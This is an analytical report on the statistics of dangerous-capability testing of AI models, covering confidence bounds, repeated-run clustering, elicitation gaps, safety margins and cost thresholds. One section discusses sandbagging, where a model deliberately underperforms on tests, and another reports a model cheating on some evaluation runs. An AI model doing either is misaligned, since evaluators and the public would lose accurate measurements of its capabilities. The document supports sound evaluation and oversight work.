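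The Wilson interval also uses a normal curve, but it calculates the error at each possible true rate instead of at the observed one. With p̂ as the observed rate and z as 1.96, its limits are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior belief about the success rate. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely beforehand, the updated belief after s successes in n runs follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. The 95 percent interval is a range that contains 95 percent of that distribution.

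For 3 successes in 10, the Wilson interval runs from 11 to 60 percent and the Bayesian interval from 11 to 61 percent. The next table gives one-sided 95 percent upper bounds from all four methods.

| Result | Normal approximation | Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 26% | 21% | 24% |
| 0 in 30 | 0% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 0 in 60 | 0% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
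| 3 in 10 | 54% | 61% | 56% | 56% |

When the decision is whether to clear a possibly dangerous model, the exact method is the only one of the three that keeps the chance of wrongly clearing a model at the line to 5 percent or less. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too conservative because it contains the true rate more often than its stated confidence level, which is a fair criticism if the goal is an accurate error bar on a leaderboard. If the line is a 20 percent success rate, the Wilson bound clears a model after 11 runs without a success, but a model exactly at the line would be cleared 8.6 percent of the time. The Bayesian bound requires 13 runs and would clear that model 5.5 percent of the time, while the exact bound requires 14 and would clear it 4.4 percent of the time.

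One advantage of the Bayesian method is that it gives the probability that the model is below the line, which a confidence interval does not. With the flat prior, 3 successes in 10 trials give a 16 percent chance that the true rate is below 20 percent. A developer could use a more informative prior, perhaps based on earlier models, but if those models were weaker, the prior would make a sudden jump in ability look like luck.

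### Clearing a model only when the upper bound is below the line

The cautious rule is to treat a model as above the capability threshold unless the upper bound on its success rate is below the threshold. This serves the same purpose as moving a licensing pass mark by standard errors, but doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed.

The opposite rule would treat a model as safe until the lower bound on its success rate is above the line. With ten runs and a line at 20 percent, a model would need five successes to be flagged. A model with a true rate of 40 percent, twice the line, would be declared safe 63 percent of the time. Mythos Preview, with 3 successes in 10 runs, would be declared safe under this rule and flagged under the cautious one, so the choice of rule can matter more than the result when there are so few runs.

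OpenAI applied the same burden of proof as the cautious rule in August 2026, when it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities. In September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated that the new model had reached that level.

The cautious rule produces many false alarms. Ten runs can never clear a model at a 20 percent line, because even ten failures leave an upper bound of 26 percent. Fourteen failures in fourteen runs can clear it, but a model with a true success rate of 10 percent, half the line, has only a 23 percent chance of failing every run, so the rule would flag it 77 percent of the time.

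More runs reduce the false alarms, because the tester can then allow a few successes:

| Runs | Successes allowed | Model at 20% wrongly cleared | Model at 10% flagged | Model at 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 77% | 51% |
| 30 | 2 | 4.4% | 59% | 19% |
| 50 | 5 | 4.8% | 38% | 4% |
| 82 | 10 | 4.6% | 19% | Under 1% |

At AISI's budget, 82 runs could use 8.2 billion tokens. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A developer who expects the model to be far below the threshold can stay with 14 runs, since a model with a true success rate of 1 percent would be flagged only 13 percent of the time.

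As with any retesting, the tester has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a tester plans 14 runs with no successes allowed, but after seeing a success extends the test to 22 runs with one allowed, and then, if the model exceeds that limit, to 30 with two allowed. This procedure would wrongly clear a model whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold 8.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.4 percent for the original 14-run test.

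### Lines far below 20 percent

For some kinds of harm, a success rate of 1 percent would already be too high. Clearing a 1 percent line takes 299 runs without a success, and a 0.1 percent line takes 2,995. False alarms are no less common at these lower lines. With the line at 1 percent, a model with a true success rate of 0.5 percent would still be flagged 78 percent of the time.

Kaur approaches the same problem by asking how much a clean result, meaning one with no harmful answers, should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a model with the higher rate would produce a clean result 77 percent as often as a model with the lower rate, so a clean result does little to separate the two. If the possible rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds of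 the higher one.

Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size work for common harms but are far too small for rare ones. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones more sharply helps much more than extra prompts. In an invented example, a team of attackers succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attempt by that team provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison between 0.1 and 0.05 percent. Nobody knows a real team's success rates against dangerous and safe models, though, and estimating them requires models already known to be one or the other.

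Sometimes a developer only wants to know whether a model can do something at all. One success that testers can reproduce is enough to show that it can, but no number of failures can rule it out.

### Ten runs of each of 20 tasks

All the bounds so far assume that runs are independent and have the same chance of success. That is reasonable for repeated attempts at one task with a fixed setup. But if testers run a model ten times on each of 20 tasks, the 200 results are not 200 independent trials, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

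The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a task are. It is 0 if knowing the task tells the tester nothing about the result, and 1 if the model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others. For m runs per task, the variance of the average score grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for ten runs per task is 5.5, so 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent trials.

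Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured ρ in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* by running AI agents up to 64 times on each question. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has questions that require tools such as web search. Khurdi reports one value for damage by office agents and quotes another from a similar benchmark, ClawsBench.

| Test | ρ | Design effect for ten runs per task | Independent trials in 200 runs |
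|---|---|---|---|
| Damage by office agents (Khurdi) | 0.21 | 2.9 | 69 |
| GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions | 0.30 | 3.7 | 54 |
| Scores on ClawsBench | 0.48 | 5.3 | 38 |
| GPT-5 on the easiest GAIA questions | 0.77 | 8.0 | 25 |

Mustahsan and colleagues describe a high ρ as good reliability, which it often is for someone choosing an agent. But a high ρ also means that most repeated runs add little to an estimate of the success rate over many tasks.

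Suppose the model succeeds in 60 of the 200 runs. The Wilson upper bound is 36 percent if a tester treats the runs as independent and 44 percent if the tester accounts for clustering with ρ at 0.5. If the threshold is 40 percent, only the tester who ignores clustering would clear the model.

This mistake is easy to make. One formula in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper divides by the total number of runs as if they were all independent, although a later formula separates the two kinds of variation correctly. Miller warns against pooling the runs. The simplest remedy is to calculate the success rate on each task and then compute the standard error from those 20 rates.

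### Error over runs and error over tasks

Whether the correction is needed depends on what the tester wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's average success rate on the tasks in the test, so the only error comes from chance variation between runs. Generalized accuracy is its average success rate on all the similar tasks the testers might have chosen, so the choice of tasks adds a second error. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even though their generalized accuracy might be the same.

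Suppose a model fails all 200 runs on the 20 tasks. With 95 percent confidence, its average success rate on those tasks is at most 1.5 percent. But it might always succeed on some other tasks of the same kind. If such tasks made up 14 percent of the pool, the testers would still have a 5 percent chance of missing them all when they picked 20 tasks. The upper bound on generalized accuracy is therefore about 14 percent, the same as if they had run each task once. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect gives a rough bound of 8 percent, but the testers can't estimate ρ when every run fails.

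For a dangerous capability, generalized accuracy usually matters more, because someone misusing the model won't choose from the testers' 20 tasks. An exception is when developers treat a single realistic simulation as the threshold itself. AISI's interval of 7 to 65 percent covers only chance variation between repeated runs on one simulated network, not differences between that network and others.

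Adding tasks reduces both errors, but repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from variation between runs. In an example from Miller, question difficulty is spread evenly and ρ is one third. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and even unlimited repetition cuts it by only two thirds. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when most of the variation is between tasks. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

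Testers may still want repeated runs for other reasons, such as calculating pass@k, which one run per task can't provide.

### Tasks that share a source

Tasks can also resemble one another. Ten hacking challenges built on the same software are less informative than ten unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

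*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked how well testers can predict this effect in advance. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems built from templates, each with many variants that use different numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 percentage points over repeated draws of problems. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95 percent intervals were the same width in both cases, and in the second they contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

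Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a typical ρ of about 0.04. Even so, forty tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Qiu could predict these losses from earlier results. Published scores from ten other AI systems were enough to plan the programming test for a typical new system, and scores from three were nearly as good. Widening the usual intervals by the square root of the design effect restored their coverage on the clustered mathematics tests to at least 93 percent. This worked for average success rates but not for pass@16, where coverage fell as low as 76 percent.

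Using earlier results is especially helpful when a test has too few sources to show how much sources differ. Standard corrections fail in this situation. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small clustered benchmarks, the only method with correct coverage was a Bayesian model that estimates how much the clusters vary. Small samples can also make the estimate of ρ too low. For the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage in one part of Khurdi's study, the estimate was slightly negative, and the method rounded it up to zero. Khurdi sensibly takes this as a sign of too little data. A developer who read it as proof of independence would set bounds that are too low.

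For dangerous capabilities, developers can estimate ρ from earlier models' results on the same tasks, but it may change as models improve. In Mustahsan and colleagues' data, ρ was 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions and 0.63 for GPT-5. Planning with the highest of several plausible values is safer.

### Uncertainty in published test results

Reporting practice varies between organizations and even within a single document. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the model's refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's section on alignment tests to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

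AISI publishes the number of attempts and successes on its network attack, so anyone can calculate a confidence interval for the success rate. Its chart of steps completed shades the range from the worst run to the best, which shows how much runs vary but is not a confidence interval. That range tends to widen as testers add runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

The June 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 averages most of its coding scores over five trials, according to Digital Applied (2026). Averaging makes a score steadier, but readers need the spread of the results and the number of tasks to know how steady it is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports that the model's success rate on hard cyber challenges rose to 39 percent from its predecessor's 17 percent, and that neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. How reassuring that last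 result is depends on the number of challenges and runs. Ten independent failures would leave an upper bound of 26 percent on the success rate, and 60 would leave one of about 5 percent.

A small difference between two models' pass rates may not show which model is better. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's average pass rates on expert-level tasks as 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. If about 24 of the 95 tasks in AISI's four-level suite are expert-level, with five runs each and a ρ of 0.5, the standard error of each model's rate is about 7 points. Comparing the models task by task, as Miller recommends, would reduce the error in the difference, because many of the same tasks are hard for both. A gap of less than 3 points would probably still be too small to rank them. The network attack results are even weaker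 evidence of a difference, with GPT-5.5 succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10.

Benchmarks often come without error bars. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared what earlier test suites report and found no measure of uncertainty for WMDP, which tests knowledge related to bioweapons, or for HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests. Draft NIST guidance, open for comment until the end of March 2026, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov.

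An outsider could not check a decision to clear a model from an interval alone. A developer should also publish the line, the planned number of runs, and the successes and attempts on each task. Outsiders could then estimate ρ and choose whether to calculate the bound for the tasks in the test or for the wider set of tasks that a misuser might try.

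## Allowing for capability that testing did not draw out

All the bounds so far describe a model as its testers ran it. Suppose a model fails 299 runs in a row, which is enough to clear a 1 percent line, but the testers gave it a poor prompt and cut every run short. A misuser with better tools and more patience might still succeed often. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers draw out of a model and what someone else could.

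Unlike the random error that the SEM measures, poor elicitation nearly always lowers scores, and more trials don't reduce its effect. Running a badly equipped model 1,000 times only gives a more precise estimate of how it scores when badly equipped. A confidence interval doesn't account for the lost points either, because testers calculate it from the scores they got.

In January, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calculates the interval by resampling its tasks, so even this wide range leaves out any capability that a better setup would have drawn out. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) acknowledges that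 nobody can prove an elicitation technique can't be improved.

Testing can also overstate ability. METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, but it would have been 3 hours 50 minutes if METR had counted the runs in which the model cheated. Testers can look for cheating in the records of their runs, but those records can't show what the model would have done with tools it wasn't given.

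### Prompts and tools

An AI agent needs software, called a scaffold, to run the model's commands and return the results to it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that in 2024 METR found that, on some tasks, how testers elicited the model's capabilities mattered much more than which version of the model they used. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

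Tools can still raise scores a lot. On one group of questions in *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgments about scientific ideas, accuracy rose from almost zero to about two thirds when models could use tools.

The evidence on better scaffolds is more mixed. METR (2026) checked whether it was underrating models by using its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of the companies' coding products. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with METR's simple loop in about half (50.7 percent) of statistical resamples. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex in only 14.5 percent. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to do much worse with Codex, where its time horizon was less than an hour, than with METR's scaffold, although the tasks weren't identical. These results suggest that METR is not missing a large gain from commercial products. But companies build those products for people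 who check in on the work, and a scaffold designed for one kind of attack might do better than any of them.

Some of the difference in scores between scaffolds comes from speed. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex than with another scaffold, Terminus-2, under the usual time limits, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers extended the limits by up to 32 times.

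### Computing budgets

The best-measured elicitation gap comes from limiting how many tokens a model may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual. The models could also submit answers repeatedly and summarize earlier work when their context window filled up.

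| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

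Gains on the software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, though, increasing the budget more than 600-fold added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

Feedback also increased the gain from repeated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not. Testers therefore have to decide whether the threat they are assessing involves such feedback. Attackers usually get feedback when hacking, so testing without it would understate the danger.

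Larger token budgets seem to matter most for hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models have an 80 percent chance of completing a hacking task that takes a person roughly 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and one that takes roughly 14 hours when given 50 million. The number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in line with the time it takes a person, so a cap cuts off the hardest tasks first. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 20 million would have recorded no successes, however many runs there were.

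In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, about 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger limit cost about $10 on average, which a misuser could easily afford.

A larger token budget does not always raise measured capability much. When METR quadrupled the budget of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on software tasks, from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, but agents can do that in software as well as in hacking, so this doesn't explain why the results differ. A developer probably has to measure how much capability its tests miss separately for each kind of danger, and again for each new model, since AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets.

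### Refusals and fine-tuning

A model that refuses a dangerous task scores zero on it, even if it could have done the task. That score is a reasonable guide to risk only while the model keeps refusing. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone with modest resources can retrain it to stop refusing.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures how much dangerous ability appears once a model's safeguards are removed. It multiplies the share of dangerous questions the model answers by its accuracy on harmless questions that stand in for the dangerous knowledge. A model that answers 5 percent of dangerous questions and gets 70 percent of the harmless ones right scores 3.5 percent. If retraining makes it answer 95 percent of dangerous questions, its score rises to 66.5 percent, even though its knowledge has not changed. In the Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 families, the gap between the two scores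 was wider for larger models. This makes sense because small models have less knowledge for safeguards to suppress, but two families are a small sample, and accuracy on harmless questions might overstate accuracy on dangerous ones.

Fine-tuning can also improve a skill, not just draw out one the model already has. For example, METR tested GPT-5 in Codex, not the version OpenAI had trained for coding. The METR researcher's informed guess was that the specialized version would not have more than doubled the time horizon.

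### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This is the hardest elicitation gap to allow for. Testers can detect a weak prompt or a small budget because scores rise when they improve it, but a sandbagging model might hold back under every setup. The gap also has no natural limit, since a model could in principle hide nearly all of an ability.

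METR checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results fitted earlier trends and other benchmarks, and read the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. It found no evidence of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and thought the model was unlikely to be able to mislead evaluators much without leaving signs of it, but it called its own evidence weak. METR also relied, without verifying them, on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had suppressed the relevant abilities or trained the model directly to hide misaligned reasoning.

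A larger safety margin is a poor remedy for sandbagging, because doubling a measured success rate of zero still gives zero. A developer who seriously suspects sandbagging needs evidence that doesn't come from the test score, or safeguards that don't depend on it.

### Improvements after the test

A test result reflects what a model could do on one date, but people keep finding better prompts and tools for a model after its release. Falling prices have a similar effect because they let more people afford large token budgets.

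METR has made one of the few explicit calculations of a margin for future progress. It covers OpenAI's later models as well as better use of the current one, and has three steps:

1. Resample past results to get many plausible pairs of figures, one for the current time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and one for how fast OpenAI's time horizons have been growing.
2. Project each pair forward six months, assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model about 60 days before this one.
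3. Take a value that only 2.5 percent of the projections exceed.

The projected time horizon was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured one. METR considered even 20 hours too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing, so the projection could have been too low by a factor of about 1.5 without changing the conclusion. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the measured time horizon rose by 28 percent, which is within this range. A gap as large as the one AISI found between small and large budgets for hacking would exceed that margin, but METR had already used a large budget and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens.

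METR's projection allows for the usual pace of progress but assumes no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

### Minimum effort and extrapolation

One way to limit the gap is to set a minimum effort for every test, such as a token budget, a set of tools and a number of attempts. This assumes that a misuser will not do much better than the minimum. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks. Irregular divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that are unlikely to succeed. The lowest point is a sensible place to stop, but it shows where a misuser gets the best value, and a wealthy attacker might pay more.

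A plateau in scores can also mislead. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a score may stop rising because the scaffold limits turns or time, rather than because the model has reached its own limit.

If testers can't run the full budget, they can extrapolate from smaller ones. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its hacking tasks. Extrapolating assumes this pattern continues, but other evidence suggests it eventually stops. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that gains per doubling shrank at large budgets. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a plateau in longer runs across ten models. Straight-line extrapolation will therefore tend to overestimate ability, which causes false alarms rather than missed dangerous models.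 The exception is a long task, like AISI's network attack, that produces no successes below some minimum budget, because a line fitted to results below that minimum predicts zero success at any budget.

Testers usually deal with refusals by testing a version of the model that does not refuse. This assumes that removing the refusals did not damage the model's other abilities, which testers can check on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

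### A 12 percent success rate and a 30 percent line

Suppose a developer will apply stronger safeguards if a misuser could succeed at a dangerous task at least 30 percent of the time. Testers run the model 50 times with 10 million tokens per run, and it succeeds 6 times, or 12 percent. The exact 95 percent upper bound is 22 percent, so the model stays below the threshold after allowing for random error alone.

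The developer also expects misusers to have up to 80 million tokens. Four of the six successes came within 2.5 million tokens, one more by 5 million and the last by 10 million, so each doubling added one success. If each of the three further doublings to 80 million also added one, the model would have 9 successes in 50, or 18 percent, which is 1.5 times the measured rate. An elicitation factor of 1.5 doesn't put the model over the threshold by itself either.

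Together they do, because 1.5 × 22 percent is 33 percent. Multiplying by 1.5 is the same as lowering the line for the measured rate from 30 to 20 percent, and a developer can work out in advance how many successes each factor allows:

| Assumed elicitation factor | Line for the measured rate | Successes allowed in 50 runs | Chance of flagging a model with a 5% measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gap) | 30% | 9 | Under 1% |
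| 1.5 | 20% | 5 | 4% |
| 2 | 15% | 3 | 24% |
| 3 | 10% | 1 | 72% |

The last column uses a model whose long-run success rate on the test is 5 percent. Even if the true factor were 3, a misuser would succeed with the model only 15 percent of the time, so every flag in that column would be a false alarm.

More runs would help with only part of the problem. If the model succeeded in 60 of 500 runs, or 12 percent, the upper bound would fall to about 15 percent, and multiplying by 1.5 would give 22 percent, which is below the line. With a factor of 2.5, the model would be at the line even if the testers knew that its success rate was exactly 12 percent.

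The factor of 1.5 is uncertain because it comes from two extra successes. The result also depends on how the developer applies the factor. Multiplying success rates by 1.5 can give impossible values, since 80 percent would become 120 percent. Multiplying the odds of success avoids this, but the developer's adjusted result would then be only 30.1 percent, barely over the line.

### How developers and the EU word their margins

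*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts seven developers whose safety policies include commitments on elicitation. The policies tend to describe the effort in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to extrapolate its elicitation resources to those "available to actors in threat models". The paper scored this promise 75 percent, partly because the developer hadn't specified what those resources were.

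Google tries to test models with the scaffolding and computing power that people are likely to use. It accepts that outsiders may try far harder than its own testers to draw out dangerous abilities, and that tests should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google does to draw out that ability. Google doesn't say how large its "safety buffer" is.

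Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that tests should give warning before a model with six times the effective computing power could reach the threshold. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

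Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers who sign should include an appropriate safety margin to allow for capabilities that testing did not draw out and for improvements after the assessment. Each developer decides how large the margin should be.

### The objection that a margin can justify any answer

In the worked example, a developer who wants to release the model could clear it by assuming a factor of 1.2, while a critic could flag it by assuming a factor of 3. Neither could prove the other wrong. Google's policy lets the company raise an alert threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Google may have good technical reasons for raising a threshold, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it did so for those reasons or for convenience.

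Critics already doubt that developers try hard enough to draw out a model's capabilities before publishing scores. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* notes that Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable to METR's, and guesses that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. Readers can only guess how good the elicitation was unless developers describe their setup. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish each capability score as a lower bound, along with the conditions under which they got it.

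Margins are guesses, as the objection says, but leaving out the margin also means guessing that the factor is exactly 1. The measurements of token budgets make that guess hard to defend for hacking, though it may be about right for medical questions. A developer can make the factor harder to abuse by fixing it before testing and basing it on past gaps. For example, it could retest last year's models with this year's tools and publish how far the old scores fell short. Better measurement would justify smaller margins, and *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one aim of research on measuring AI risk.

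The developer doesn't need to know the factor exactly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that simplifying assumptions should be "true enough" for the decision. With 6 successes in 50 runs and a 30 percent line, the decision changes at a factor of 1.34. Factors of 2 and 3 would both flag the model, so the two sides can stop arguing about which is right and look for evidence that the factor is below 1.34.

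## Weighing missed dangerous models against false alarms

Even with a margin for elicitation, a developer may not know whether a model is above a capability threshold, so it has to decide how much doubt is enough to act on. The cost rule for licensing exams works here too, with a dangerous model in place of an unqualified candidate. The developer should act when:

probability that the model is dangerous ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

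If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 1/21, or 4.8 percent. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, a probability of 0.1 percent is enough.

The next table applies the rule to the earlier dangerous-skill test, which has an SEM of 4. True scores are 60 for dangerous models and 50 for safe ones, and 5 percent of new models are dangerous.

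| Cost ratio (miss ÷ false alarm) | Act at a probability of | Trigger | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 59.7 | 47% | 0.8% | 79% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 54.9 | 10% | 11% | 30% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 52.3 | 3% | 28% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 48.7 | 0.2% | 63% | 8% |

A model that scores 50 on this test has about a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous. A developer who considers missing a dangerous model 20 times as bad as a false alarm should clear this model, and one who considers it 1,000 times as bad should not, even if they agree about the evidence.

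### What to count as a cost

| Error | Cost | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangerous model | Attacks or accidents that the safeguards would have prevented | Victims and the public |
| Missed dangerous model | Lawsuits, lost trust and an emergency recall | The developer and its customers |
| False alarm | Building and running the safeguards | The developer |
| False alarm | Refused requests and weaker answers | Legitimate users, such as security staff and biologists |
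| False alarm | Late or lost access | Customers, and people who would have gained from their work |

Lost sales matter to the developer, but adding them to the customers' full loss would count some of the same money twice, because customers who can't buy the model keep what they would have paid.

The harm attributed to a missed dangerous model should include only what the safeguards would have prevented. If criminals could do the same damage with another company's model, restricting this one achieves little. That reasoning is correct for a single decision but risky as a general policy, a problem Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). If every developer treats its competitors' models as part of the background risk, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

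### Safeguards and withholding need different triggers

Most safeguards cost the same whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. In that case the rule becomes simpler, and the developer should act when:

probability that the model is dangerous × harm prevented ≥ cost of the response

Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm if the developer released it with no extra safeguards. Safeguards would cost $100 million and prevent 80 percent of the harm, or $8 billion. They are worthwhile if the model has at least a 1.25 percent chance of being dangerous.

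Withholding the model would prevent all of the harm but cost $2 billion in lost benefits. Compared with doing nothing, this is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is at least 20 percent. But withholding costs $1.9 billion more than using the safeguards and prevents only $2 billion more harm, so it is worth choosing over them only if the developer is at least 95 percent sure that the model is dangerous.

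| Harm from a dangerous model without safeguards | Use safeguards from a probability of | Withhold instead from a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.25% | 95% |
| $100 billion | 0.125% | 9.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.95% |

A single trigger for "the model is dangerous" therefore makes little sense unless it is tied to a particular response. Better safeguards also weaken the case for withholding the model. If they prevented 99 percent of a $100 billion harm, only $1 billion would remain, and withholding would never be worth its extra cost.

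### Limits on risk in other industries

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given amount of harm may be. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For each plant, the UK's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

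The yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so these limits don't provide a single number to use for AI. Some regulators also give extra weight to large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 10,000 times rarer than one that kills 10, although it is only 100 times as deadly.

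Maritime regulators have tried to weigh risks against benefits directly. They worked out how much benefit to society justifies the risk of one death, using airline revenues to measure that benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since many of its benefits, such as scientific discoveries, may never show up in a developer's revenue.

They say that whoever sets a risk threshold has to choose a ratio of false negatives to false positives, but they don't propose one. They favor a larger safety margin for more serious and less reversible harms. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

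### Estimating the harm from cyberattacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to turn test scores into estimates of harm:

1. Choose specific scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success.
3. Estimate these figures for a world without AI.
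4. Choose tests whose scores bear on them.
5. Ask experts how much a model with a given score would change each figure.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result.

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies this to nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check such models against.

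Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a compact version to compare how developers release their models. For each kind of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). One part of this is ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, which they put at 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million per success. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10 percent more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60 percent of these would succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across ten kinds of attack, the added harm totals $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model online.

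| How the developer releases the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $67.9 billion |
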